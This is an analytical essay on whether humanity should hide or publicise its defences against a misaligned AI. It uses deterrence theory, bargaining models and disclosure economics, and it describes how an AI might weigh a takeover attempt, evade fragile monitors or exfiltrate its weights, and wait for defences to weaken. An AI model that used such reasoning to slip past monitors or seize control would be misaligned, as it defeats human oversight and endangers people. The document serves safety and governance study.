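# Whether humanity should conceal or advertise its capacity to resist a misaligned AI

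## What humanity could hide or show, and what a misaligned AI has to decide

A misaligned AI is an AI system whose goals conflict with those of the people it affects. A capable enough system might try to take control from humans, and it would have reason to consider first how well they could resist. Humans have some influence over what it believes about this. They can publish their methods for monitoring AI systems and rehearse shutdowns openly, keep such things secret, or reveal only part. This choice is a problem in deterrence, which means discouraging someone from an action by making it look unattractive. Most deterrence theory comes from the study of war between states.

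A defence can deter a misaligned AI only if the AI knows about it, but an AI that knows about a defence may learn to beat it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes the military form of this dilemma. The title comes from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will answer any nuclear attack by destroying all life on earth, but keeps it secret, so it deters nobody. That machine would have worked equally well if everyone had known about it. Green and Long worry more about capabilities that stop working once the other side understands them. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines, and kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make the submarines harder to hear. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the United States needed years to recover even some of the ability it lost. A government can also announce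 such a capability without proving it, but Green and Long expect the adversary not to believe it.

### Capability, resolve and two ways to deter

Humanity's capacity to resist is everything that lowers an AI's chance of winning a conflict with humans. It includes both capability and resolve. Capability is what humans can do against an AI, such as detecting it, shutting it down or keeping vital systems running. Resolve is how much they are willing to sacrifice to use that capability. For example, humans might have a switch that cuts the power to a group of data centres, but using it would take resolve if hospitals and banks run on the same machines. An AI that knows about the switch may still doubt that anyone would use it.

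Deterrence by denial discourages an attempt by making it unlikely to succeed, while deterrence by punishment does so by threatening a penalty afterward. Manual controls that let a power grid run without computers contribute to denial. Threatening to delete every copy of a model that joins an attack is deterrence by punishment. Punishment depends more on resolve, because humans would have to carry out the threat after the event, when doing so may gain them nothing. It also mostly applies to an AI whose attempt has failed, since humans who have lost control are poorly placed to punish anyone.

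A defence is robust if it stays effective when the adversary knows how it works, as a tank or an ordinary missile does in Green and Long's account, and fragile if it loses much of its effect. The manual controls on the power grid are fairly robust because an AI with no physical reach gains little from knowing about them. A monitor that looks for one telltale pattern in an AI's network traffic is fragile because an AI that knew the pattern could avoid producing it.

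### What there is to hide or show

"Showing a defence" can mean several things, and humans can decide on each separately. The table uses the invented example of a monitor that watches the AI systems in a data centre and can cut their power.

| What humans could disclose | What they would make known about the monitor |
| --- | --- |
| Existence | Some data centres have such a monitor |
| Strength | In trials it caught nine out of ten attempts by test systems to copy themselves elsewhere |
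| Mechanism | It looks for a particular pattern in outgoing traffic |
| Location | It runs in these data centres and not in those |
| Conditions of use | It cuts the power by itself, or it waits for an official to agree |

Partial disclosure means revealing that a defence exists or works while hiding its mechanism, location or timing. For the monitor, that would mean publishing the trial results and keeping the traffic pattern secret. Disclosing the conditions of use can show resolve as well as capability. If an AI knows that the monitor cuts the power without waiting for anyone, it has less reason to hope that officials will hesitate. Humans may also choose strategic ambiguity, deliberately leaving an adversary unsure of their capability or how they would respond.

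In *Selective Disclosure*, a study of long-term competition between great powers, Mahnken advises military planners to consider which capabilities to reveal, when to reveal them, and how much to disclose. Green and Long assess which capabilities to reveal by considering how hard each would be to replace and how easily the adversary could counter it. Their later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, similarly argues that states in peacetime are more likely to signal a secret capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt the adversary's ability to respond.

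### The bargaining model of war

How an AI would use such information depends on what it is deciding. The usual starting point is political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which observes that war between states destroys things both sides value, so there should be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Explaining why rational parties go to war therefore requires identifying what stops them from reaching or keeping such a settlement.

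In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies this model to AI. He treats AI and humanity as two parties in dispute over a stock of resources, whose size we can set at 1. If they fight, the AI wins with probability p, the war destroys a fraction d of the stock, and the winner takes the rest. On average, war is worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to humanity. In Goldstein's example, one side has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the resources, so war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to that side. It would prefer war to a status quo that left it with less than 0.4.

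Now suppose the two sides consider a deal that gives the AI a share x and leaves 1 − x to humanity. The AI does at least as well from the deal as from war if

x ≥ p(1 − d).

Humanity does at least as well if 1 − x ≥ (1 − p)(1 − d), or in terms of the AI's share,

x ≤ 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

Both sides can accept any x between these limits. With Goldstein's numbers the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Its width is always d, because the resources that war would have destroyed are exactly what a peaceful deal leaves over for the two sides to divide. (Goldstein's preprint prints the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d). That is what war is worth to the other side, and on his own numbers it would shrink the range to the single point 0.4.)

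If human defences cut the AI's chance of winning from 50% to 30%, the deals acceptable to both sides shift to those that give the AI a share between 0.24 and 0.44, and humanity keeps more at each point in this range than at the matching point in the old one. But the AI has to know about the defences, because an AI that still puts its chances at 50% will refuse any share below 0.4.

Resolve is easier to see in Fearon's version of the model. He measures each side's cost of war relative to the value it places on the issue in dispute. The deals both sides would accept give side A between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>. Capability affects p, while resolve affects the cost term. People who care a great deal about what they would lose have a small c<sub>B</sub> even if the war would be terrible, so they will concede less to avoid it.

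### Why the two sides may disagree about who would win

The model predicts peace only if the parties roughly agree on p. Fearon illustrates this with two players dividing $100, each of whom can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum. If both think the odds are even, fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them at least $31. If each is certain of winning, fighting is worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

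Smaller disagreements can also prevent a deal. In the AI case, no deal is acceptable to both sides if the AI's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds humanity's estimate of that chance by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of resources that war destroys. This threshold is 0.25 when war destroys a fifth of the resources. Suppose the AI puts its chance at 70% and humans put it at 40%. The AI will accept no less than 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the resources, but humans will concede no more than 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52.

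Goldstein thinks this kind of disagreement is unusually likely between AI and humans because an AI's strength is so hard to judge. One reason is that AI and humanity have never fought a war, whereas human rivals have often fought over the same territory before. AI and humans might fight over access to information or control of large parts of the internet, and there is little record of such conflicts. It is also hard to predict how attacks designed for carbon-based bodies would work against silicon, and biological and chemical weapons might have no effect.

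The AI systems themselves also make it hard to predict who would win a war. Researchers measure AI ability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, but there is no obvious way to convert a test score into a chance of victory. Training produces strategies that designers did not write and cannot easily read. AI systems often behave unpredictably in settings unlike those they trained in. They may also make decisions within nanoseconds, and Goldstein sees no good way to predict how that would affect the outcome.

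Difficulty alone does not produce disagreement, as Goldstein concedes. Two sides could be equally in the dark and arrive at similar odds. He has three reasons for doubting that they would:

- AI systems and humans may analyse the same data in quite different ways.
- Humans are likely to be overconfident. People who assume that AIs can never be more than docile tools will in effect put their own chance of victory at 1.
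- Each side has a reason to bluff, and a bluff goes further when the other side starts out so uncertain.

Most of this concerns how well humans can judge an AI. Hiding or showing defences affects how well an AI can judge humans, and only some of Goldstein's reasons apply to that. The lack of precedent makes judgement harder for both sides, but poor benchmarks and unreadable training mainly make it harder for humans. So an AI might have a much better estimate of p than humans do, and human defences might be the main thing it doesn't know about.

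Disclosure can also resolve only some disagreements. On Fearon's account, two fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so any difference between their estimates must come from private information. Humans could remove that kind of difference by telling the AI what they know. But if the two sides reason differently from the same facts, which Fearon would class as bounded rationality, complete openness might not bring their estimates any closer. It also wouldn't reduce human overconfidence.

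Private information is hard to share. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan had the better intelligence service and knew how much a decade of reform had improved its army, and most historians think its government would have accepted a compromise. But Japan could not persuade the Russians by telling them its army was good, because they had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. Russia conceded little, and Japan went to war.

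Fearon uses a small model to show why plain statements have so little credibility. If an announcement costs nothing, a state will make whichever one gets it the best treatment, whatever its real strength, so its rival learns nothing from it. A state can inform its rival only through a costly signal, an act that would be worthwhile only for a party with the claimed strength or resolve. Fearon's examples include building weapons and mobilising troops.

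### The attempt threshold

When no bargain is on offer, an AI may have to choose between trying to take control and continuing to cooperate. The second essay in Joe Carlsmith's series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* describes this as a comparison between the AI's best "rogue" option, meaning its best plan for seizing power that humans did not intend it to have, and its best non-rogue option. The value of the rogue option depends on how likely it is to succeed, what the AI gains if it does, how much the AI dislikes what it must do along the way, and how bad failure would be. Carlsmith compares the AI to an employee who is thinking about hacking her company's payment system. She sees a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would have to lie, steal and live on the run. She has to weigh that option, including the risk of getting caught, against keeping her job.

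Write V for the value to the AI of a successful attempt, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the way there. Write F for the value of a failed attempt and C for the value of cooperating. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, the AI prefers it to cooperation when

pV + (1 − p)F > C.

Provided that success is better than failure, this is the same as

p > (C − F)/(V − F).

The right-hand side is the attempt threshold, the chance of success above which an AI prefers attempting to take control to cooperating.

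An AI for which V = 100, F = 0 and C = 40 has a threshold of 40/100, or 0.4. Suppose that an attempt would succeed with probability 0.2 if human defences are strong and 0.6 if they are weak. An attempt is then worth 20 to the AI on average against strong defences and 60 against weak ones, compared with 40 for cooperating, so the AI does better to cooperate in the first case and to make an attempt in the second. If it does not know which defences it faces, it has to weigh the two cases by how likely it thinks each of them is.

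The 0.4 here is a probability, unlike the 0.4 in Goldstein's example, which is a share of resources. Goldstein's condition for preferring war to a status quo share q, p(1 − d) > q, is a special case of the threshold rule, with V = 1 − d, F = 0 and C = q.

Deterrence by denial lowers p, while deterrence by punishment lowers F, which raises the threshold. If humans could make failure worth −100 to this AI instead of 0, the threshold would rise to 140/200, or 0.7, and the AI would hold back even when defences were weak. Humans can also raise the threshold by making cooperation more attractive. At C = 70, it is again 0.7. If an AI expects to be no better off under cooperation than after a failed attempt, its threshold is zero and only a perfect defence will deter it.

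Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out what cooperation might be worth to an AI that humans could switch off. The AI earns a reward r at every time step and values each step at 99% of the step before. While it cooperates, it faces a 1% chance of permanent shutdown per step, which makes cooperation worth about 50r. Permanent control is worth 99r, minus the one-off cost of seizing it, so the AI gains by confronting humans whenever that cost is below about 49r. However, Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, and the cost of trying were negligible, the AI would confront humans only if it put its chance of success above 50/99, or about 0.51, and would otherwise keep cooperating.

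### Which AIs the question concerns

In the example, hiding or showing defences can change the AI's choice because the threshold of 0.4 lies between its chances of success against strong defences (0.2) and weak ones (0.6). An AI with chances of 0.95 and 0.99 would make an attempt in either case, and one with chances of 0.01 and 0.1 would not make one in either case. Hiding or showing defences therefore matters only for an AI that has a chance of success but is unsure of it.

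Goldstein similarly limits his argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power, which he describes as a wide "middle" of the range of AI capabilities. Systems far weaker than humans pose little risk, and systems far stronger need no more strategy than a person stepping on an anthill. Carlsmith explains the upper limit by considering the AI's incentives. He argues that if an AI could take over very easily and by many routes, it could ignore the prospect of failure and could probably find a route that avoided anything it disliked doing, so even a slight preference for having control would be enough reason to try.

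These models don't determine how wide the middle is. Carlsmith gives one reason it could extend some way up, which is that the first superintelligent AI would arrive in a world where many somewhat weaker AIs had already worked on cybersecurity and monitoring, rather than in today's world. This depends on the weaker AIs staying on the human side, and he regards several AIs acting together as harder to guard against than one acting alone. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, is less hopeful about the upper end. He assumes that as AI systems grow more capable, any given loss that humans can impose on them shrinks relative to what the systems can produce, and that they depend less on human labour and infrastructure. On that assumption, human defences can affect an AI's choice only for a limited period, and an AI that expects to grow stronger might wait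 for it to end.

All of this assumes that the AI weighs outcomes strategically. Mohseni argues that a bargaining model requires only that the two parties can have different preferences, that each can affect how well the other does, and that the way they divide resources depends on what each would get if cooperation broke down. The parties need not negotiate, and the model describes what an AI reliably does without assuming anything about its inner states.

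Deterrence requires somewhat more, because the AI's beliefs about human defences have to affect what it does. Carlsmith's list of prerequisites suggests that the AI has to make plans, choose between them by their consequences and carry them out consistently. It also has to care about consequences far enough ahead for power to be worth acquiring, and seizing power has to be among the plans it considers. Carlsmith thinks AI agents already meet many of these conditions, and that developers will keep producing agents that do, because they want systems that can run long projects by themselves. An AI that did harm without such planning could not be deterred, and humans would have to rely on their defences actually working.

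## The argument for advertising defences

For an AI that does plan in this way, the case for showing it human defences rests on three premises:

1. An AI attempts to take control only if it puts its chance of success above its attempt threshold.
2. Its estimate of that chance depends on what it knows about human defences.
3. True evidence that the defences are strong lowers the estimate.

If all three hold, humans with strong defences can prevent some attempts by showing what they have.

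In *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviets waste their doomsday machine as a deterrent by keeping it secret, which serves no military purpose. Their ambassador tells the Americans what the machine will do only after a rogue American general has ordered a nuclear attack.

Humans could waste a defence against AI in the same way. Suppose engineers can run a power grid by hand and practise this every month, but never mention it anywhere an AI could learn of it. An AI that thinks the grid would collapse without computers might attempt something it would otherwise have ruled out. Military planners accept this reasoning for some of their capabilities. Green and Long quote Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who announced in 2016 that his department would reveal some capabilities for deterrence and conceal others for use in war.

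### Testing the premises

The first premise holds for any AI that weighs outcomes by how likely they are, but the threshold may be so low that strong defences make no difference. Humans might even lower the threshold by showing their defences, if the AI takes them as a sign that it will fare badly under human control.

The AI's estimate of its chances depends on what it knows about human defences and on what it thinks of its own abilities, which humans may be less able to influence. The information also has to reach whoever makes the decision. The general in *Dr. Strangelove* acts without his government, so telling Washington about the Soviet doomsday machine might not have stopped him. A company that runs thousands of copies of a model has a similar problem if it shows its defences to one copy and a different copy tries to defeat them.

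True evidence about the defences lowers the AI's estimate of its chances of success only if the AI thought they were weaker than they are. If it overrates them, learning the truth will encourage it. So the argument supports showing strength, but not being open about everything. Humans may also misjudge their defences, and if they are as overconfident as Goldstein expects, they might show off one whose flaws a more capable AI can see.

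Even a lower estimate prevents an attempt only if it falls below the threshold. Take the AI from the earlier example, with a threshold of 0.4 and a chance of success of 0.2 against strong defences and 0.6 against weak ones. If it thinks strong defences have probability q, it expects to succeed with probability

0.2q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 − 0.4q.

If the AI thinks strong defences are only 30% likely, it expects a 0.48 chance of success and makes an attempt. If the defences are in fact strong, the attempt leaves both sides worse off than cooperation would. The AI gets 20 on average instead of 40, and humans run a one in five risk of losing control. If humans could prove that their defences were strong, the AI would lower its estimated chance of success to 0.2 and cooperate. The proof need not be conclusive, because the AI holds back once it thinks strong defences are at least 50% likely.

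### Why silence can look like weakness

If strong humans gain by proving their strength, an AI can infer that humans who offer no proof are probably weak. The same reasoning applies to a seller who knows more than buyers about a product. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that such a seller will reveal everything under certain conditions. According to Duke University's lecture notes *Disclosure models* (2025), the seller must be able to prove its claims at no cost, and buyers must know that it has the information.

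Jiang (2023), in *Verifiable Disclosure with Strategic Withholding*, illustrates Grossman's logic with a manager who wants to sell a firm for as much as possible. The firm is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 1. If no manager disclosed anything, buyers would pay the average, 1/2. But then every manager whose firm is worth more than 1/2 would prove it. Buyers would realise that the remaining firms are worth between 0 and 1/2, and offer only 1/4 for them. Managers with firms worth more than 1/4 would then disclose too, and the price offered for the rest would fall again. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the manager of the worst firm has nothing to gain from disclosure.

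The running example has only two kinds of defence, so unravelling takes one step. Strong humans prove their strength, and the AI therefore infers that silent humans are weak and expects a 0.6 chance of success against them.

With a wider range of possible defences, unravelling would stop partway. A buyer pays a little more for each improvement in the firm, but the AI only chooses whether to make an attempt. Suppose it would do so only if its chance of success were above 0.4, and that its chance could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. If humans stayed silent, the AI would expect a chance of 0.5 and make an attempt. Humans whose defences hold its chance below 0.4 would therefore prove this. The AI's average chance against the remaining humans would be 0.7, but they would have no reason to disclose anything, because the truth would not stop the attempt. Humans with strong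 defences would need to prove only that the AI's chance is below 0.4, not how far below.

### When humans have reason to stay silent

Humans with strong defences gain nothing by proving it if the AI would hold back anyway. An AI that thinks there is a 70% chance that the defences are strong expects only a 32% chance of success, so it cooperates with humans who reveal nothing, whether their defences are strong or weak. In that case, regularly proving strength can do harm. If a company published its monitoring results every quarter and then stopped, an AI might conclude that the monitoring had started to fail.

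The table compares the two situations on the assumption that the AI's initial belief matches the real odds and that the AI knows whether humans make a practice of proving their strength when they have it.

| AI's initial belief that defences are strong | Its expected chance of success without further evidence | Chance of a takeover if humans never show their defences | Chance of a takeover if strong humans always prove their strength |
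| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.48, so it attempts | 0.48 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |
| 70% | 0.32, so it cooperates | 0 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |

The case for advertising is stronger when AI systems initially believe human defences are weak. If they already believe the defences are strong, advertising protects nobody and exposes humans if their defences turn out to be weak.

Senders may also stay silent because of what they would lose by disclosing. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises earlier work in which senders below some level of quality stay quiet because they would lose more than they gained. For humans, the largest loss may be a fragile defence. The AI may not know whether humans face this loss. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models such cases, where only the sender knows what it would lose by disclosing.

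This makes silence harder to interpret. Suppose half of all strong humans have a defence they cannot risk showing, and the rest prove their strength. If an AI initially thought there was a 30% chance that humans had strong defences, it would expect 15 strong cases for every 70 weak ones among silent humans. It would then put the chance of strong defences at about 18% and its own chance of success at about 0.53. Silence is still evidence of weakness, though no longer proof, and the AI still makes an attempt.

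Humans may also say nothing because they don't know how strong they are. *Information Divergence* credits the economist Ronald Dye with showing in 1985 that unravelling is incomplete when silence might just reflect ignorance. This seems to describe defences against AI well, since humans may have little firm evidence to withhold.

Bond and Zeng (2018), in *Silence is Safest*, connect non-disclosure with uncertainty about what the audience wants. They cite a study of restaurant hygiene ratings in which the highest-rated restaurants did not display their ratings, while others with fairly high ratings did, to stand out from worse ones. *False Modesty* gives other examples of people hiding or understating their merits, such as anonymous donors and advertisers who undersell good products. An AI that learned about people from cases like these might not infer much from their silence about their defences.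 Humans may also be unsure whether a misaligned AI would treat proof of their strength as a reason to cooperate.

### Bluffing

This argument assumes that humans can prove their strength. When the ambassador in *Dr. Strangelove* describes the doomsday machine, the American general Buck Turgidson dismisses it as a trick. His suspicion is reasonable, because a country without such a machine could have told the same story.

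A bare claim has the weakness that Fearon found in announcements that cost nothing. If weak humans would always make it too, the AI still thinks strong defences 30% likely after hearing it, and still makes an attempt. But suppose the AI thinks that weak humans would falsely claim to be strong only with probability b, while strong humans always make the claim. After hearing it, the AI should put the probability of strong defences at

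0.3/(0.3 + 0.7b).

The AI holds back if b, the probability that weak humans lie about their defences, is below 3/7, or about 0.43, because it then considers strong defences more likely than not. If the AI expected weak humans to lie one time in ten, it would think strong defences 81% likely and put its own chance of success at about 28%.

However, if the AI believes a claim, weak humans will want to make it too. If they are free to choose, they will always make it, and an AI that understands this will set b at 1 again. A bluff then works only on an AI that underestimates how often humans bluff. For a plain statement to be credible, strong humans need a reason they would have stayed quiet had they been weak, such as a rule against lying to AI systems that they keep even when lying would help them.

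An AI may have more reason than a rival government to suspect a bluff. A government can check claims with its own spies and satellites, but an AI may have only the information people give it. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, the researcher Lukas Finnveden argues that AI systems could reasonably distrust whatever humans tell them, because humans have so much control over their memories and inputs and so often test them on made-up scenarios. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), which develops his ideas, adds that by default a model cannot tell a representative of the company from an outsider pretending to be one. There is also no law against defrauding an AI.

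### What could count as proof

The most direct proof would be a test that the AI can inspect. Humans could give it the full records of trials in which similar systems tried to get past a monitor, or let it make harmless attempts of its own. If those attempts keep failing, it has evidence that does not depend on what humans tell it. But the developer controls the test environment and may have made the monitor look better than it is. The more the AI can inspect, the more it will learn about how the monitor works.

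Humans could instead bring in an outside auditor, who has a separate reputation to protect and less reason to exaggerate. The AI would still have to believe that the auditor exists and that the developer did not write the report. Finnveden discusses this problem for companies' promises to AI systems. People will discuss a public promise online, and later models will train on those discussions. A discerning model might judge that nobody could have faked so much natural-looking conversation. A well-known audit could become credible in the same way. Forethought's draft goes further by having a company put its internal logs and messages about its honesty policy into the training data, and forbidding it to filter out examples of violations.

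Past performance is harder to fake if outsiders saw it, but humans can still choose which part of the record to show. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) models a sender who can hide poor early returns by pretending to have a shorter trading record. Unravelling fails in this model because the sender cannot prove that there is no further evidence. Humans who ran a hundred trials of a monitor and published only the last twenty would be doing the same. They could guard against suspicion of this by announcing each trial beforehand.

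They would also have to keep the evidence up to date. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* models a sender who has exact information about something that keeps changing, and a receiver who does not know how old that information is. When certifying its age costs money, only senders with fairly fresh information pay. By the same reasoning, an AI could assume that an undated audit is old.

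### What deceiving AI systems costs

Finnveden's main concern is with deals. Humans might want to pay a misaligned AI to reveal its goals, or to stop hiding what it can do. If they have often invented such offers as experiments, the AI may suspect that this offer is another one and that the payment will never come. He makes three proposals, which companies could adopt separately or together:

- They would never deceive AI systems about deals, or put them in fake situations that closely resemble a real offer.
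- They would choose an "honesty string", a particular sequence of characters, and always tell the truth when it is present. They would filter it out of messages from ordinary users.
- They would compensate AI systems for harm they suffer as a result of helping humans, especially if humans had deceived them.

He applies the rule about deals to past research. In one experiment, researchers studying "sleeper agents" (models deliberately trained to hide harmful behaviour) offered a model something like a deal and did not follow through even when it confessed. He recommends against repeating this. He thinks better of an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt offered Anthropic's model Claude a deal to reveal its misalignment and kept the main commitments, although the prompt also contained false statements about how Anthropic trained the model.

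Finnveden would not protect claims about defences in the same way. He would allow companies to deceive AI systems about their strategic environment and the safety measures meant to constrain them, because this makes the measures harder to subvert. He thinks humans could get most of the benefit without strictly lying, by telling the systems that some of what they have seen on these subjects is false, without saying which parts. Either policy would give an AI a reason to discount a true statement that its monitors work well. A company that kept its word on every deal might therefore still struggle to convince an AI that its defences are strong.

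The honesty string could avoid this problem, since it would cover any statement made with it, including one about the results of a monitoring trial. But it would also bring back the problem of silence, because an AI may ask why humans have not used the string to vouch for their defences. Forethought wants companies to use its version, a pair of "honesty tags", only rarely, and says that a model should not normally treat their absence as significant evidence of deception. If AI systems accepted this, humans could stay quiet about their defences without seeming weak.

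Forethought also tries to give models reasons to trust the tags. A compliance officer would review every recorded use each quarter and publish a report, and the company would promise not to retaliate against whistleblowers. The company could still test some models with false statements inside the tags, provided it had trained them to expect this.

Anthropic has taken a less definite position. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company wants its model to have. In it, Anthropic promises to tell Claude what it needs to know about its situation. The company says it cares about being honest with Claude, but is still working out how to balance this against other needs, such as testing Claude in artificial scenarios that would be dangerous or infeasible to stage for real. At the least, it hopes to help Claude trust it "when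 it counts", and to establish trusted communication in both directions. It also asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not Claude thinks it is being tested. Anthropic has not yet given Claude a rule for telling which of the company's statements to believe.

Although artificial tests may damage trust, giving them up could remove a deterrent to attempts. Suppose the AI that expects a 0.48 chance of success comes to believe that half of its apparent opportunities are tests, in which an attempt cannot succeed. Its estimate falls to 0.24, and it holds back. Finnveden's rule about deals is meant to keep this deterrent, since humans could go on faking opportunities to seize power while never faking an offer. He would also avoid threatening AI systems at all, which would rule out advertising punishments but still allow humans to tell an AI truthfully that its attempt would probably fail.

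### A message to any future AI

Turchin (2021) has already written to a future AI without waiting for a trusted channel. *Message to Any Future AI* addresses an unfriendly AI that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent, and gives it around 40 arguments for sparing humanity. The text dates from 2017 or earlier. Turchin expects any AI interested in improving itself to read what people have written about such systems, and worries that much of this literature amounts to advice on taking over the world.

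In part of the message, Turchin advertises defences. He tells the AI that humans may be able to switch it off with a circuit breaker it does not know about, and may be watching for any attempt to find one. The breaker might be in the AI's source code, in which case the AI would take it along if it escaped. He adds that some kinds will never appear in public. An AI cannot safely check whether any of this is true, because searching might trigger the breaker. He argues that this should restrain even an AI with no breaker, as long as humans are committed to installing them.

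The argument works only if the AI gives some credence to the breakers, and the message offers no test result, audit or past case to support them. Turchin would have had the same reason to write the message if no breaker existed. He concedes that most arguments of this kind are weak, but hopes that at least one of the many he has collected will work. He also argues that an AI could look after humanity with a millionth of its resources, so even a small chance of benefit would justify doing so. That argument could matter to an AI that has already won, but it does little to discourage an AI from trying to win.

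The message also describes an earlier effort with a similar weakness. In 2007 Rolf Nelson promised that if humans ever built a friendly AI, it would simulate the rogue AIs that might have arisen instead, and switch off any that destroyed humanity in the simulation. A real rogue AI would then have to wonder whether it was in such a simulation. Turchin points out that the rogue AI might not believe that a friendly AI would ever exist, or that Nelson could ask the friendly AI for anything.

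Such messages could also backfire. Turchin acknowledges that an AI persuaded that it lives in a simulation might start serving the goals of its imagined creators instead of its real ones. A commenter on *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, another such message, doubted that its arguments would lead an AI that preserved humans to give them lives worth living. Turchin regards messages as a last line of defence, worth trying because they require so little, and estimates that publishing his raises humanity's chances of survival by around one per cent.

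## The argument for concealing defences

An AI that learns how a defence works may find a way around it. Showing defences, which is meant to influence what an AI believes about its chances of success, could therefore improve those chances. The philosopher Jakob Stenseke develops this worry in *Counter-productivity and suspicion* (2025), which discusses the control problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI). This is the problem of how humans could control a superintelligent being whose goals might conflict with theirs. Stenseke argues that people who worry about this problem have a reason not to talk about it.

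In *Don't talk about the AGI control problem*, a short post about the paper, Stenseke recalls how the idea came to him about ten years earlier, after he read Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on AI risk. He thought that if a superintelligence ever emerged, public discussion of control strategies might help it resist them. He dismissed the idea as silly, but it seemed less so when he returned to it and noticed that few people had discussed it.

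### Stenseke's argument from counter-productivity

Stenseke's central claim is that unless people keep their work on the control problem secret, a misaligned AGI could use it to resist control. He also argues that open discussion may make humans look threatening. The central claim depends on several premises. A misaligned AGI has to be possible despite efforts to prevent one, which anyone working on control already accepts. It also has to be able to find and understand what humans have published, which seems likely for a system more intelligent than the people who wrote it.

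The most disputable premise is that the published work would help the AI. A burglar learns little from reading that a vault has thick steel walls but a lot from reading when the guards change shifts, and research on control contains both kinds of information.

In *First rule of the AI control problem*, a talk from February 2025, Stenseke put the claim more cautiously, saying that without secrecy, nobody can ensure that a misaligned AGI will not turn the work against its purpose. This is hard to deny, but secrecy offers no guarantee either, so the claim does little to settle whether to publish something. To decide that, humans would have to estimate how much publication would help a misaligned AI and how much it would help humans.

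Stenseke does not claim to have made that estimate. He says his arguments give "pro tanto" support to a policy of not talking about control, meaning that they count in its favour but other reasons could outweigh them. He finds the objections to his arguments unsuccessful, but after considering objections to the policy itself, he concludes that it is unclear whether people should adopt it. These positions are consistent. Someone can accept that publishing control research would help a misaligned AI and still think that researchers have to publish, because they cannot solve the problem without reading and correcting each other's work.

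Concealment is also difficult in practice. One researcher who stays silent achieves little while others keep publishing, because an AI needs to read about a defence only once.

Stenseke thinks the arguments probably extend, though less directly, to research on alignment, which tries to give AI systems acceptable goals. If alignment succeeds, there will be no adversary to read the research, but if it fails, a misaligned AI could learn from the same papers how humans check a model's goals and adjust its behaviour to pass.

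Stenseke ends with recommendations on what people can safely discuss, whether or not they adopt the policy. The argument from counter-productivity suggests sorting topics by what a misaligned AI could do with the information. It could do little with a survey of how likely experts think a takeover is, but a lot with a list of the behaviours that trigger a monitor's alarm. Whether to keep defences secret also seems safe to discuss by this test, since people can do so, as he does, without describing any particular defence.

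### Fragile and robust defences

Suppose an AI wants to copy itself out of a data centre, and its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, take up 1,000 gigabytes. The traffic monitor from the earlier example is fragile, since an AI that knew which pattern it detects could disguise the weights. Now suppose the data centre's only outgoing connection can carry at most one gigabyte a day. This defence is robust, because an AI that knows about the limit still needs 1,000 days, or almost three years, to send its weights out. The AI may use the knowledge to plan a slow leak or look for a different route, but knowing the limit doesn't weaken it.

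Cryptographers have long preferred defences that don't depend on hiding how they work. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs required that a military cipher remain secure even if the whole system fell into enemy hands. Only the key, a short piece of information that the users agree on, should have to stay secret. Many people in an army have to know how its cipher works, and the enemy will capture some of them. If a key leaks, the army can pick another the same day, but replacing the system could take years.

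Kerckhoffs's principle is that designers should build a system so that publishing its design would do no harm. People sometimes cite it as a reason to publish everything, but designers who follow it may still keep the design secret as an additional obstacle.

A good cipher puts nearly all of its secrecy into the key. Designers of defences against AI can follow this rule only in part, because there is no comparable general method for a monitor that has to judge whether an AI's behaviour is suspicious. Such a monitor has to respond to some features and ignore others, and an AI that knew which features mattered could avoid them. Humans will therefore probably have some fragile defences, and the argument for concealment applies mainly to these.

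### When disclosure destroys the deterrent

In the running example, the AI makes an attempt if it puts its chance of success above 0.4, and its chance against strong defences is 0.2. So far, disclosure has not changed the 0.2. Suppose humans can prove their strength only by revealing something about how the defences work, and that this raises the AI's chance. The defences still deter the AI if its chance rises to 0.35, but at 0.45 it makes an attempt, with more than twice its original chance of success.

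The table shows what happens to humans whose defences really are strong, assuming that an AI keeps its initial belief when humans reveal nothing.

| AI's initial belief that defences are strong | Humans conceal them | Disclosure raises the AI's chance to 0.35 | Disclosure raises the AI's chance to 0.45 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | It attempts, with a 0.2 chance of success | It holds back | It attempts, with a 0.45 chance of success |
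| 70% | It holds back | It holds back | It attempts, with a 0.45 chance of success |

If the AI starts at 70%, humans still gain nothing by disclosing their defences, and now they may lose a great deal. If it starts at 30%, disclosure is the best policy when it gives up little secrecy and the worst when it gives up slightly more.

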